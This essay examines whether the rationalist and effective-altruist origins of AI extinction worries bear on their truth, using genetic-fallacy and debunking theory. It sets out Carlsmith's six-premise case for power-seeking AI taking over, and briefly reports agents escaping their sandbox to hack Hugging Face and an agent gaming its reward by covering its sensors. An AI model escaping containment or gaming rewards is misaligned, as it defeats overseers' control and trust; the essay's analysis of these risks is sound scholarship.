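# Does an Idea's Origin Bear on Its Truth? Genealogical Debunking and the Case of AI Risk

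## What is in dispute: beliefs, their origins and the case of AI risk

People who make genealogical arguments judge a belief by its history, including who first held it, what led people to adopt it and whose interests it has served. Philosophers have applied such arguments to religion, morality and political doctrine. In recent years, critics have applied them to the view that artificial intelligence could escape human control and wipe out or permanently subjugate humanity. Each case raises the question of how much people can learn from a belief's history about whether it is true.

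Josh Marshall, the journalist who founded the political news site Talking Points Memo, wrote about this question there in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, had just left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about the technology, and a newspaper profile placed his formative years in London's "rationalist" subculture. Marshall thinks that rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (which he abbreviates to ERL), at least in their popular versions, are a mix of absurd ideas. He writes that it gives him "a lot of pause" that so many people who predict an AI catastrophe come out of that world, but he argues that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine."

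Marshall accepts one inference, from the origin of a warning to lower confidence in it, and refuses another, from its origin to its falsehood. The refusal is easy to defend, because what AI systems will do does not depend on who first worried about them. The inference he accepts needs more argument than it seems to. A community's strange ethics would count against its predictions about software if the same bad habits of reasoning produced both, or if a reader had been taking the predictions on trust. Marshall, who says that he lacks the background to judge such matters himself, is partly in that reader's position. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, rejects even the milder inference, which he calls "The Weirdo Argument". Many people in AI safety are a bit odd, he grants, and he sees in that no reason to discount what they claim.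 (Singal gives money to effective altruist causes, and tells his readers so.)

### The movements and their names

The rationalists, a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to improve how people make decisions and arrive at true beliefs, according to Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Effective altruists want to use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a hostile account, gives the example of malaria bed nets, which cost $2 to $5 each and save a child's life for every 600 nets. An analyst using this method compares other charities with that cost of roughly $1,200 to $3,000 per life. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. On this view, preventing extinction matters a great deal because it protects everyone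 who might yet live. The three groups overlap, though many people who pay for bed nets have no opinion about AI.

The acronym TESCREAL comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. It stands for transhumanism (the project of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits), extropianism (an optimistic strand of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term), cosmism (which Asterisk considers nearly the same as extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. Torres, a former longtermist, told the podcast host Kelly Hayes that this "bundle of ideologies" is shaping the world. Using the acronym implies that the seven belong together, which Asterisk disputes.

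Hardly anyone disputes that these movements shaped the fear of AI. Landau-Taylor, a critic, writes in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that the now influential version began in debates among academics and people on the internet and took form among rationalists and effective altruists. Singal, a sympathiser, also says that the worried come disproportionately from these movements. The worry has since spread beyond them. David Thorstad rejects a leading argument for it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), but lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among those who have voiced it. Marshall, in a later piece for Talking Points Memo, finds people from the three movements "ubiquitous" among those who build advanced AI as well as among those who warn about it. So the shared background cannot by itself explain what a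 person thinks ought to be done.

### Truth, confidence and defeat

Christoph Kelp, in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, imagines a fan who holds tickets for tonight's concert and has checked the date three times. The fan then gets a message saying that a band member is ill and the show is off. The fan's belief that the band will play tonight is no longer justified. Suppose, though, that somebody sent the message by mistake and the band does play. The belief was true all along because the band played, but the fan was still wrong to keep it after reading the message, because the fan's evidence no longer supported it.

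Justification and confidence both come in degrees. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who packs an umbrella because she puts the chance of rain at 0.7 has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain, without believing outright that it will. The "p(doom)" that people in the AI world quote to one another is, Singal explains, a credence that AI will doom our species.

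Philosophers call information that lowers the justification of a belief a defeater. John Pollock sorted defeaters into two types, which Matthew McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* (2021) illustrates with a news story. A reader believes a Buzzfeed report that an official induced a witness to lie under oath. If the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* independently report that the official did not, the reader has a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the claim false. If she learns instead that Buzzfeed relied on one anonymous source with a personal stake, she has an undercutting defeater, which Pollock defines as a reason to doubt that her grounds would exist only if the claim were true.

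Some invented numbers show the difference between the two. A reader starts with a credence of 0.1 in the charge and thinks the Buzzfeed story is twelve times more likely to appear if the charge is true than if it is false. Reading the story raises her credence to about 0.57. If she then learns that the story would have appeared either way, her credence returns to 0.1. Denials that are twenty times more likely if the charge is false would instead lower it from 0.57 to about 0.06, below where she began. An undercutter cancels the support that the suspect evidence gave, but it is not evidence against the claim itself, and it leaves the reader's other evidence in place.

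Kelp's example of a stopped watch illustrates the same point without arithmetic. A man reads 8:22 from a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The watch would have shown 8:22 at any hour, so he should stop relying on it when he learns it has stopped, even though the time is in fact 8:22.

Most serious arguments from origins try to undercut the support for a belief. Singal reports one by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote in the *New York Times* that leading AI figures who talk of apocalypse are speaking as rationalists always do about AI, and that nobody should infer they have seen evidence hidden from the rest of us. If Newport is right, they would have said the same things with or without the evidence. Their statements would then be a poor reason for alarm, but they wouldn't be a reason for reassurance either.

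An undercutter also has to target the grounds on which somebody actually holds the belief. Scott Sturgeon argues that discrediting information about a source defeats a belief only if the believer thinks the belief rests on that source. McGrath accepts something close to this for direct perception but denies it for beliefs inferred from other beliefs. On either view, a discreditable history of rationalism does more to undermine the belief of a person who took the danger of AI on Yudkowsky's word than that of a person persuaded by laboratory results.

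### Finding an idea and testing it

A woman wakes from a dream convinced that she left the oven on, goes downstairs and finds that she did. The dream explains why she formed the belief, but her evidence for it is what she saw. In *Experience and Prediction*, Hans Reichenbach (1938) made this distinction for science, between how a thinker finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public. He called these the context of discovery and the context of justification, and held that the theory of knowledge deals only with justification. A sociologist may report that astronomers are often musical, or that most of them belong to the bourgeoisie, but such facts are not part of the content of astronomy.

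People who call the origins of AI safety irrelevant are in effect placing them on the discovery side of the distinction between discovery and justification. That distinction is less sharp than their argument requires. Reichenbach said that his division between what belongs to the content of knowledge and what lies outside it was not sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains that for Bacon and Newton, a good method of reaching a result also counted as proof of it, so asking how someone reached a result was a way of asking whether they were right. The distinction works best once a claim has been checked, and nobody can yet examine a superintelligent machine. Until a claim can be tested, a lay reader may have little to judge it by except the quality of the thinking that produced it.

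### The argument whose origins are in question

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) divided the case for alarm into six premises, and Thorstad named each one. Each premise is stated here in plain words and marked as empirical, a forecast or a value premise. Present evidence can test an empirical premise directly, while a forecast can be tested that way only after events unfold, and a value premise concerns what would be good or bad.

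1. Possibility (forecast). People will be able, at a bearable cost, to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, engineering and persuasion, and that make plans with an accurate grasp of what power would do for those plans.
2. Incentives (empirical, projected forward). Companies and governments will have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
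3. Alignment difficulty (empirical). It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking (forecast). Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage; Carlsmith's threshold is a trillion dollars.
5. Disempowerment (forecast). Some of this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost control of its future, whether through extinction or through survival on the machines' terms.
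6. Catastrophe (value). That outcome would be an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith set 2070 as the date by which all this would happen, though he notes that the main arguments do not need a date. He makes each premise conditional on those before it, so the six credences can be multiplied to give a credence in the whole. Six credences of 0.6 give a total of about 0.05, and six of 0.7 give about 0.12. Carlsmith's own total was about 5 per cent in April 2021 and more than 10 per cent a year later. Moderate doubt about a single premise therefore lowers the total but rarely reduces it to zero. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident in either direction, a conclusion that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites.

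Objectors dispute different premises. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker rejects premise 1. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through people to all-knowing machines, because any system solves some problems well and others badly. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that the same progress will eventually pass the human level.

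Premises 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that power, resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek them. Thorstad objects that even if power would help an agent, it does not follow that many agents will pursue it, still less that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that money would serve many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other things too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a "default tendency" towards power-seeking in instrumentally rational agents, but concedes that reaching catastrophe takes two further premises: that developers cannot reliably remove the tendency before deployment, and that superhuman agents with it would do catastrophic harm. The paper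 also observes that Thorstad's case is mainly negative. In Pollock's terms, he undercuts the argument but does not rebut its conclusion.

Training can instil goals that nobody wanted. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that such cases involve simple systems, and that GPT-4o refused, giving sensible moral reasons, when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cancer cure. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about autonomous agents. Singal recounts that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, while pursuing their assigned task. This incident makes premise 3 harder to dismiss, but falls far short of establishing premise 5.

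Thorstad lists philosophers who would deny premise 6, though it looks uncontroversial. Some think the world is no better for containing people who would otherwise never exist, and others think our successors might be wiser than we are. Longtermism is relevant to this dispute, but if premise 5 means that everyone now alive is killed, nobody needs a theory about future generations to call that a catastrophe.

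*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and traced the disagreements mainly to forecasts and causal claims rather than to values. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. One podcast is a narrow sample, and across all topics speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Even so, a critic who discredits the movements' ethics is probably attacking premise 6, while most of the disagreement is about premises 1 to 5.

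### What critics object to in an origin

Newport charges that something other than evidence produced the belief. If he can show this, he has an undercutter against whichever premises people came to hold in that way.

Others object to a belief because of its backers. After Coxon's resignation, *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, by the pseudonymous blogger DataRepublican, set out to chart the effective altruist network behind the calls for a slowdown. In the same season, the US Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". An objection to a belief's backers is weaker than an objection to its cause, because money and allies can gather around an idea after people have found good reasons for it.

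A third complaint concerns the belief's function, or what it does for the powerful. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) makes this complaint in the title of *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct a common version, the Distraction Argument, according to which talk of extinction encourages investment and lets technology executives dominate policy, and so distracts from the harms AI does today. These are effects of the belief, and they count as part of its origin only if the critic also claims that the belief spread because of them. The Distraction Argument's six premises and its conclusion could also all be true together.

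The last complaint is about framing. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a scenario of extinction or subjugation that "dwarfs the significance of all other problems" and says this scenario has influenced how funders allocate resources. A critic who objects to the framing can accept Carlsmith's probability for each premise and still ask why, of all the dangers AI poses, this one came to set the agenda, which better evidence about AI systems would not explain.

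## The genetic fallacy and its exceptions

Defenders of a belief with an awkward history often accuse its critics of the genetic fallacy. Erol, in *Genetic Fallacy*, traces "genetic" to the Greek and Latin words for origin, so the name has nothing to do with genes.

The American philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel usually get the credit for the term "genetic fallacy". Their *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934) was probably the most influential textbook on its subject in the United States in the first half of the twentieth century, according to the biographical article *Nagel, Ernest*. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, quotes their definition of the fallacy as the supposition that the history of a science, an art or a social institution can "take the place of a logical analysis" of its structure. Suppose a historian shows that geometry grew out of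 the need to re-measure flooded fields. Her finding does not establish whether a given theorem follows from the axioms, and she commits the fallacy if she offers it as an answer to that question. The definition still allows people to study origins, and it covers flattering histories as well as shameful ones.

Later textbooks broadened the term. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, found that some call it a fallacy to judge a belief by its origin at all, while others call it a fallacy only to reject a belief on that basis. He gives the case of a politician who takes a position on gun control because a study showed that she would otherwise lose. Her motive does not show that the position is wrong, just as losing donations over it would not show that it was right. A handbook chapter, *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), defines the fallacy as drawing a conclusion about a claim's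 truth solely from its origin, and most of what follows depends on the word "solely".

### Proof and evidence

The genetic fallacy, in its modern sense, is to conclude that a claim is false because it came from a bad source. Ward gives the example of an imaginary version of himself, Andy, who claims that someone is closely monitoring everything he does, mainly because he has paranoid schizophrenia. Concluding from this that Andy's claim is false is deductively invalid, because the conclusion could be false even if the premises are true. People worried about Andy's health may really be watching him.

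A critic can make the argument valid by adding the premise that whatever a person claims because of paranoid schizophrenia is false, but that premise is not believable. Ward uses the case of Jason to show how such premises go wrong. Jason believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 only because he hit his head as a child. Anyone who held that head injuries cause only false beliefs would have to conclude that the cube root of 27 is not 3.

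A belief's bad source might be evidence against it without proving it false. Ward thinks this evidence is weak in Andy's case, since people are more likely to keep watch on someone they know to be ill. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, takes the opposite view of a similar case in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. He argues that if a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you stop taking him seriously, even though the CIA could be listening.

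Some invented numbers reconcile the two. Say that the CIA taps one phone in 100,000 among people like the friend, and that a healthy man would be a thousand times more likely to complain of a tap if there were one than if there weren't. His complaint would then raise your credence from 0.00001 to about 0.01. Once you learn of the diagnosis, you know he would have complained anyway, so your credence falls back to 0.00001. Now say that relatives closely watch one patient in five with Andy's condition. If you discount Andy's complaint in the same way, your credence that someone is watching him is still 0.2. In both cases the diagnosis only undercuts the testimony, and the CIA story is absurd because such taps are rare.

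A belief's origin seldom shows that the belief is false. Klement separates unreliable ways of forming beliefs from anti-reliable ones, which produce more false beliefs than true ones. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable, but it is right half the time. Only an anti-reliable process gives a reason to think a belief false, and Klement finds few of them. He suggests two examples: teenagers who believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and people who trust an astrologer's very detailed predictions.

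The astrologer's predictions mostly fail because a detailed prediction can be wrong in many ways, so nearly all detailed predictions made at random are false. A long, specific story from a worthless source is therefore less likely to be true than a yes-or-no answer from the same source. Carlsmith's six-premise argument about AI is such a story, so if a worthless source were its only support, a credence of 0.5 would be far too high.

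Ward ends by defending a modest form of criticism from origins, which undercuts one of the believer's premises. The believer can answer by finding better support for that premise, but the criticism will still have led her to check it.

### What best explains a belief

A belief's origin can also support it, and Klement thinks origins support beliefs more easily than they discredit them. When a person with good eyesight believes the cat is on the mat because she sees it there in daylight, the cause of her belief is an excellent reason to think it true.

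People rarely know the causes of beliefs so directly and usually have to infer them. Klement describes being sure, before the event, that Athens would host the 2004 Olympics, though he couldn't remember how he learned it. He knows he doesn't get such convictions from eight-balls, so the best explanation is that he read it in a newspaper or learned it in some other reliable way. The belief is therefore probably true. This is a form of abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation. It starts from the fact that someone holds a belief and argues that the best explanation involves the belief's being true, or at least likely to be true.

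Suppose six people in six villages, none of whom has spoken to the others, ring the police on the same night to report a green fireball heading north. They could all be lying or mistaken, but a real fireball explains much better why they agree on the colour and direction. If the odds of such a fireball on any one night are 1 to 1,000, and each report is ten times more likely if there was a fireball than if there wasn't, then each independent report multiplies the odds by ten. Three reports make the fireball as likely as not, and six bring the odds to 1,000 to 1, a credence of about 0.999.

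Now suppose the police find that all six heard the story in the same pub from a man who made it up to win a bet. The bet explains the callers' belief without any need for a fireball. Even if the man had been an honest witness, six people repeating him would have counted as only one report, and the odds would have been 1 to 100. But he would have told the story whether or not there was a fireball, so the calls are no evidence of one and the odds return to 1 to 1,000.

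Klement considers arguments that a belief's truth best explains why people hold it. A critic can respond with a better explanation that does not involve the belief's truth. If the critic is right, the argument fails, though the belief may still be true. One of Klement's examples is an argument for historical Christianity: whole communities have long accepted that the scriptures describe a real man, and his existence best explains this. A critic might answer that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the tradition better. Klement does not endorse either side. He argues that the critic's answer sounds like a standard genetic fallacy but is a fair reply because the original argument already appealed to the causes of the belief.

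The same exchange takes place over AI. People who cite the number of eminent researchers who fear extinction are assuming that good evidence of danger best explains the fear. Newport's charge that leading figures in AI are talking as rationalists always have offers a rival explanation, so it is not a fallacious reply to that argument. Whether it is the better explanation depends partly on how many researchers reached their view independently and how many picked it up from a shared source.

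### Whether the label is any use

Boudry thinks the label "genetic fallacy" misleads people, because it suggests that every argument from origins has a faulty form. His example is the Ouija board. People rest their hands on a glass, which moves from letter to letter and spells out messages that nobody present admits to writing. Scientists explain this by the ideomotor response, tiny muscle movements that people make without noticing. Boudry doubts anyone would insist that the belief in ghosts is as likely to be true after this explanation as it was before. The explanation does not prove that there are no ghosts, but he points out that deduction settles few questions in real life.

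He allows one exception. The history of a belief no longer matters, he says, when someone has a rock-solid independent justification for it. Someone may have been drunk when he came to believe that there is no largest prime number, but that doesn't matter if he has the proof in front of him. For the same reason, the tobacco industry gained nothing logically by pointing out that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public.

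The exception fits poorly with Boudry's further claim that there is no principled distinction between reasons for a belief and causal explanations of it, because he needs that distinction to separate the proof from the drinking. He also overreaches about religion. Many cognitive scientists of religion think that evolution left people too quick to detect agents, so that they mistake a rustle in the leaves for somebody. Boudry argues that this account undermines religious belief more than older accounts did, because it also explains the intuitions that believers offer as reasons, such as the sense that someone designed nature. That is a good point. But he adds that the science explains why belief in God seems compelling "despite its falsity", and no account of the belief's causes could establish that it is false. A reader commenting on the post fairly objected that Boudry confuses the truth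 of a claim with the quality of somebody's reasoning about it.

Boudry draws a distinction that is useful for any argument from origins. A critic has to show both that the story about the origin is true and that, if true, it would count against the belief. Freud traced belief in God to the guilt of a primeval band of sons who had killed their father. Boudry grants that this story would undermine the belief if it were true, but adds that few scientists now take it seriously.

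Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose influence is among the origins at issue in the AI dispute, offered a more careful rule in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). He distinguishes a belief's original cause from its present standing, which depends on everything people now know for and against it. On his rule, a critic commits the fallacy by presenting the origin "as if it settled the issue" when other justifications exist. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since established it so firmly that, Yudkowsky says, it would not matter if the idea had come from random computer images or a fraudulent spiritualist. Without evidence that strong, he thinks, people do need to consider where an idea came from, and he takes up a reader's suggestion to call this "the genetic heuristic".

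Ward similarly counts an inductive argument as fallacious when its premises support the conclusion less than the arguer claims. Yudkowsky's rule applies this standard to origins, so a critic may use a bad origin as evidence but may not exaggerate its weight.

Yudkowsky also advises people who find out that one of their main sources was bad to doubt everything they took from it, because people tend to find support everywhere for an idea once they have it. But they should not simply adopt the opposite view. Someone who has left the rationalist movement and follows this advice would rework the case for AI danger from the beginning, without assuming that it must be wrong.

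### No support, some support, overwhelming support

The origin of Kekulé's idea mattered much more the morning after his dream than it does now. The table illustrates this with invented figures. A trusted source's word raises people's credence in a claim from 0.2 to 0.5. They then learn that the source would have vouched for the claim whether or not it was true. The middle row adds independent evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the bottom row adds evidence that is 10,000 times as likely.

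| Other evidence | Credence while people trust the source | Credence after they discount it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Some | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Overwhelming | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |

In the top row, the claim loses all the support its source gave it, so its credence falls back to 0.2, where it began, rather than to zero. Yudkowsky's rule therefore needs a small correction, because taken literally it lets a critic treat the origin as settling the matter whenever no other justification exists. Kekulé's dream may have had some value even at the start, since the dreamer was a chemist. A colleague who heard about it might reasonably have tested the ring structure before testing a stranger's guess.

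Discrediting the source makes almost no difference in the bottom row, which is why Boudry and Yudkowsky can call the origin irrelevant in the cases of smoking and benzene. Strictly speaking, the origin matters less as other evidence accumulates, but there is no particular point at which it stops mattering.

Most disputed beliefs belong in the middle row. Discrediting the source weakens the claim as much there as in the top row, but the claim is still as likely as not. A critic who considers only the discredited source is wrong, and so is a defender who says the other evidence makes the source irrelevant. The calculation also assumes that the other evidence is independent, which is often hard to establish. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines a drug company's scientists who prove, honestly and carefully, that a drug does not cause the side effect everyone fears. Because they worked so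 hard on that side effect, they never look for others. Their results are sound, but the company's interest determined which results exist.

Some premises of the AI extinction argument have more independent support than others. Anyone can see from what companies spend that they have strong reasons to build powerful AI systems, no matter who first pointed this out. The forecast that a loss of control would be permanent depends much more on the reasoning of the people who made it, so their reliability matters more.

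A delusion, a bet and a toy that answers at random are obviously bad sources of belief. The philosopher Guy Kahane calls such causes "off-track" processes. Critics of AI safety point to less obvious ones, such as a subculture, rich donors and an alleged descent from eugenics. Klement agrees with the logicians that class, gender, race and political motives do not show a belief to be false, unless someone can argue that they make beliefs likely to be false. A critic who wants only to lower confidence in a belief has less to prove, but must still say which origins are evidence of error.

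## Debunking arguments: when the causes of a belief undermine it

The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines two pills, one that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo and one that makes them believe he lost. You believe he lost, and then you learn that someone once slipped you the pill for that belief. Joyce asks whether this should undermine your faith in the belief and answers, "Of course it should." McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, quotes the passage as a case in which a belief's history plainly matters.

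Finding out about the pill doesn't change the fact that Napoleon lost, but it does change how sure you are entitled to be. Somebody who took the other pill feels as certain as you do, so neither of you can treat that certainty as evidence of what happened in 1815. This example assumes you have only the pill to go on, though in real life you would also have schoolbooks.

### The general form

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out a form of argument that fits the pill and a great many other cases:

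- Causal premise: some process explains why a person believes a claim.
- Epistemic premise: that process is off-track.
- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

An off-track process tends to produce a belief whether or not it is true. Kahane's simplest example is a person who flips a coin to decide what to believe, but most off-track processes are far from random. A doting mother who would admire anything her son did forms her beliefs in a very predictable way. Philosophers have made debunking arguments about many subjects, including colour, free will, mathematics, ordinary objects and time (Korman, 2019, *Debunking arguments*).

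An argument of this form undercuts the justification for a belief but does not show that the belief is false. Kahane adds that both sides of a dispute may hold their views because of processes that do not track the truth. If two people have taken different Napoleon pills, both should stop being sure, even though one of them is right.

The exception is the rare anti-reliable source that Klement described. McBrayer's example is a fuel gauge that reads full. If the driver learns that the wire to the tank has snapped, which is like learning about the pill, she should form no view about how full the tank is. If she learns that the factory fitted the float wrongly, so that a full reading means an empty tank, she has good reason to think the tank is empty.

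Critics tend to give the causal premise too little scrutiny. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane suggests that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken an interest in physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but that is no reason to doubt the theory. An off-track cause undermines a belief only if it leaves no room for a process that tracks the truth.

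Kahane's example of this is the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if so, the disease may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe. Or it may have given him the belief and then a motive to look for good reasons, which then sustained it. Kahane calls this post hoc justification, as distinct from post hoc rationalization, in which the off-track influence also shapes the reasons. To use the disease against Marx, a critic has to show that it did more than lead him to the idea.

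### Three tests for an off-track process

Kahane relies on an intuitive understanding of "off-track". *Genealogy of Belief* (Srinivasan 2015), an Oxford course handout, describes several more exact tests that a debunker might use and the problems with each. The best-known tests concern sensitivity, safety and explanation.

A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. Your belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo looks insensitive, because whoever slipped you the pill would presumably have slipped you the same one had he won. But if the pill came from a historian who had checked the archives, and who would have given you a pill for the opposite belief had Napoleon won, your belief would depend on the facts, even though you would be no better able to defend it. So a belief with a strange origin can still track the truth.

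The sensitivity test breaks down for claims that could not have been false. Suppose that a third pill makes people believe that 9 plus 8 is 17. To apply the test, we have to ask what a pill-taker would believe if 9 plus 8 were not 17, but that is impossible. On the standard logic of such conditionals, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so it is true both that she would still believe the sum and that she would not. The test therefore cannot distinguish her from a child who worked it out. Many philosophers hold that basic moral truths are also necessary, so this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to debunk moral beliefs.

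The sensitivity test also rules out knowledge that nobody wants to give up. If you were a handless brain in a vat, fed your experiences by a computer, you would still believe that you were not. Your belief therefore fails the test, and you do not know that you are not a brain in a vat. But having hands entails that you are not one, so you do not know that you have hands either, unless people can fail to know what plainly follows from things they know. Robert Nozick accepted that they can. Srinivasan shows that this would be awkward for a debunker of morality, because we could know a particular moral judgement without knowing the principle behind it. If slavery were not bad, we might well think it bad anyway, so the belief that it is bad fails the test. The belief that Pharaoh treated the Hebrews badly because slavery is bad passes, since the most obvious way for it to be false is that Pharaoh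 enslaved no one, and then we would not have believed it.

On Srinivasan's definition, a belief is safe if the person could not have an untrue belief in a relevantly similar case. In her example, Johnny correctly guesses that 9 plus 8 is 17. His belief is unsafe because he could easily have guessed 18, even though the sum could not have been different. The test therefore works for necessary truths. As expected, the belief caused by the pill is also unsafe, because someone could easily have slipped you the other pill.

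Now suppose the factory only ever made the pill for Napoleon's defeat. Since there was no other pill to take and the battle is long over, you could not easily have ended up with a false belief about it. Your belief is safe, but your certainty is no better evidence about Waterloo than it was before. A defender of the test could count pills about other battles as relevantly similar cases, but then she has to say which cases are too different to count. Srinivasan raises the same worry about beliefs in general: it is unclear whether a life with a different history and different beliefs is "relevantly similar" to yours.

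A debunker may have strong evidence, but not proof, that a belief is unsafe, and such evidence can be misleading. Srinivasan describes Ben, who carefully completes a long deduction without error but knows from experience that he usually makes a mistake in deductions of that length. Philosophers dispute whether he should still believe his conclusion. Kelp's case of the concert-goer, who should have given up a true belief after receiving a mistaken message, suggests that Ben should at least become less confident.

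The explanatory test comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. On this test, a belief is in doubt when the best explanation of why you hold it doesn't involve its being true. In his example, you see children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and you immediately judge that this is wrong. To explain why you think there are children and petrol, we assume that they are there. Harman held that we need not assume the act really is wrong to explain why you think it is. The belief caused by the pill clearly fails the test, even if the factory made only one kind of pill, because the explanation involves a chemical and a person who wanted you to swallow it, not the battle.

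However, people know some truths that cause nothing, such as those of arithmetic. Srinivasan suggests that explanations need not be causal, and gives the example of geometry explaining why a square two inches wide will not fit inside a circle two inches across. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues similarly that if people sometimes believe moral truths because they recognise them, an explanation of those beliefs that mentions only causes that science can study will be as incomplete as it would be for competent mathematics.

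Beliefs about the future raise a simpler difficulty, because future events can't cause present beliefs. A forecaster may still have excellent grounds for predicting rain tomorrow, since the low pressure that will bring the rain also produced her forecast. A fair version of the test has to accept shared causes of this kind. Most of the disputed premises in Carlsmith's case for AI risk are forecasts, so a critic can't undermine them by pointing out that no AI catastrophe has caused anyone to fear one. The critic has to show that people would fear a catastrophe even without the facts that would make one likely.

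### Street's Darwinian argument

The best-known debunking argument of recent decades is about morality. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses it against realists, who hold that some truths about what is good, right or worth doing do not depend on any of our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. A creature that treated the danger of an act as a reason to do it would do things like run off cliffs, while one that valued its survival would leave more descendants. People across times and cultures tend to judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return favours, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish whoever did it. Hardly anyone makes the opposite judgements. Street thinks the influence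 was indirect. Selection shaped inherited, unreflective tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and our considered judgements grew out of these. She admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative, but says her argument needs only something roughly like them to be true.

Street's second premise is that realists must say whether these evolutionary pressures had any relation to the independent truths they believe in. If they say there was none, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might get there, but only by luck, and Street concludes that most of our value judgements would probably be mistaken. Thinking hard about them does not help, in her view, because people can only assess some value judgements in the light of others, which evolution has also shaped.

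Suppose instead that realists say there was a relation. They must then hold that our ancestors did better because they grasped truths about value. Street's third premise is that this is a poor scientific explanation. Seeing a predator coming obviously helps an animal to survive, but it is much less obvious how an ancestor could benefit from perceiving an independent fact that children matter. On Street's rival explanation, ancestors who cared for their children left more of them, whether or not there was any such fact. This explanation also covers judgements that many of us now reject, such as that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of our own group. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, disputes Street's premise and argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed.

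Together the premises imply that if realism is true, we are probably wrong about most of what we value. Street finds this so implausible that she gives up realism. If what is valuable ultimately depends on our own attitudes, evolution could not have pushed those attitudes away from independent truths about value. Joyce gives a similar argument but accepts the sceptical conclusion, at least about morality, though he thinks we might keep moral talk as a useful fiction. As Kahane observes, anyone who already rejects realism has no reason to worry about either argument.

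### Assuming some moral truths

Realists often reply by assuming a moral truth and explaining how evolution led us towards it. If survival and social harmony are good, it is no coincidence that our values fit the truth, because natural selection favoured creatures who valued survival and, in a social species, harmony. Srinivasan compares this to two causally unconnected quantities, such as rainfall in the Amazon and a Dutch commodity market, that move together because the same mathematical structure governs both. Explaining why each follows its own pattern is enough to explain the match.

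Critics object that this begs the question. The process under suspicion is what led us to believe that survival is good. A man who has taken the Napoleon pill could defend himself in the same way, by arguing that Napoleon lost, that the pill made him think so, and that the pill was therefore accurate.

Realists can answer that everyone has to start from some assumptions. We think that evolution gave us reliable eyes because our ancestors needed to see predators, and we know about predators partly from using our eyes. Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, holds that we can reasonably make assumptions about moral truth that help explain how we could know it. The debunker must then show that these assumptions are unreasonable, but if she has a good reason to reject them that doesn't depend on evolution, her debunking argument is superfluous.

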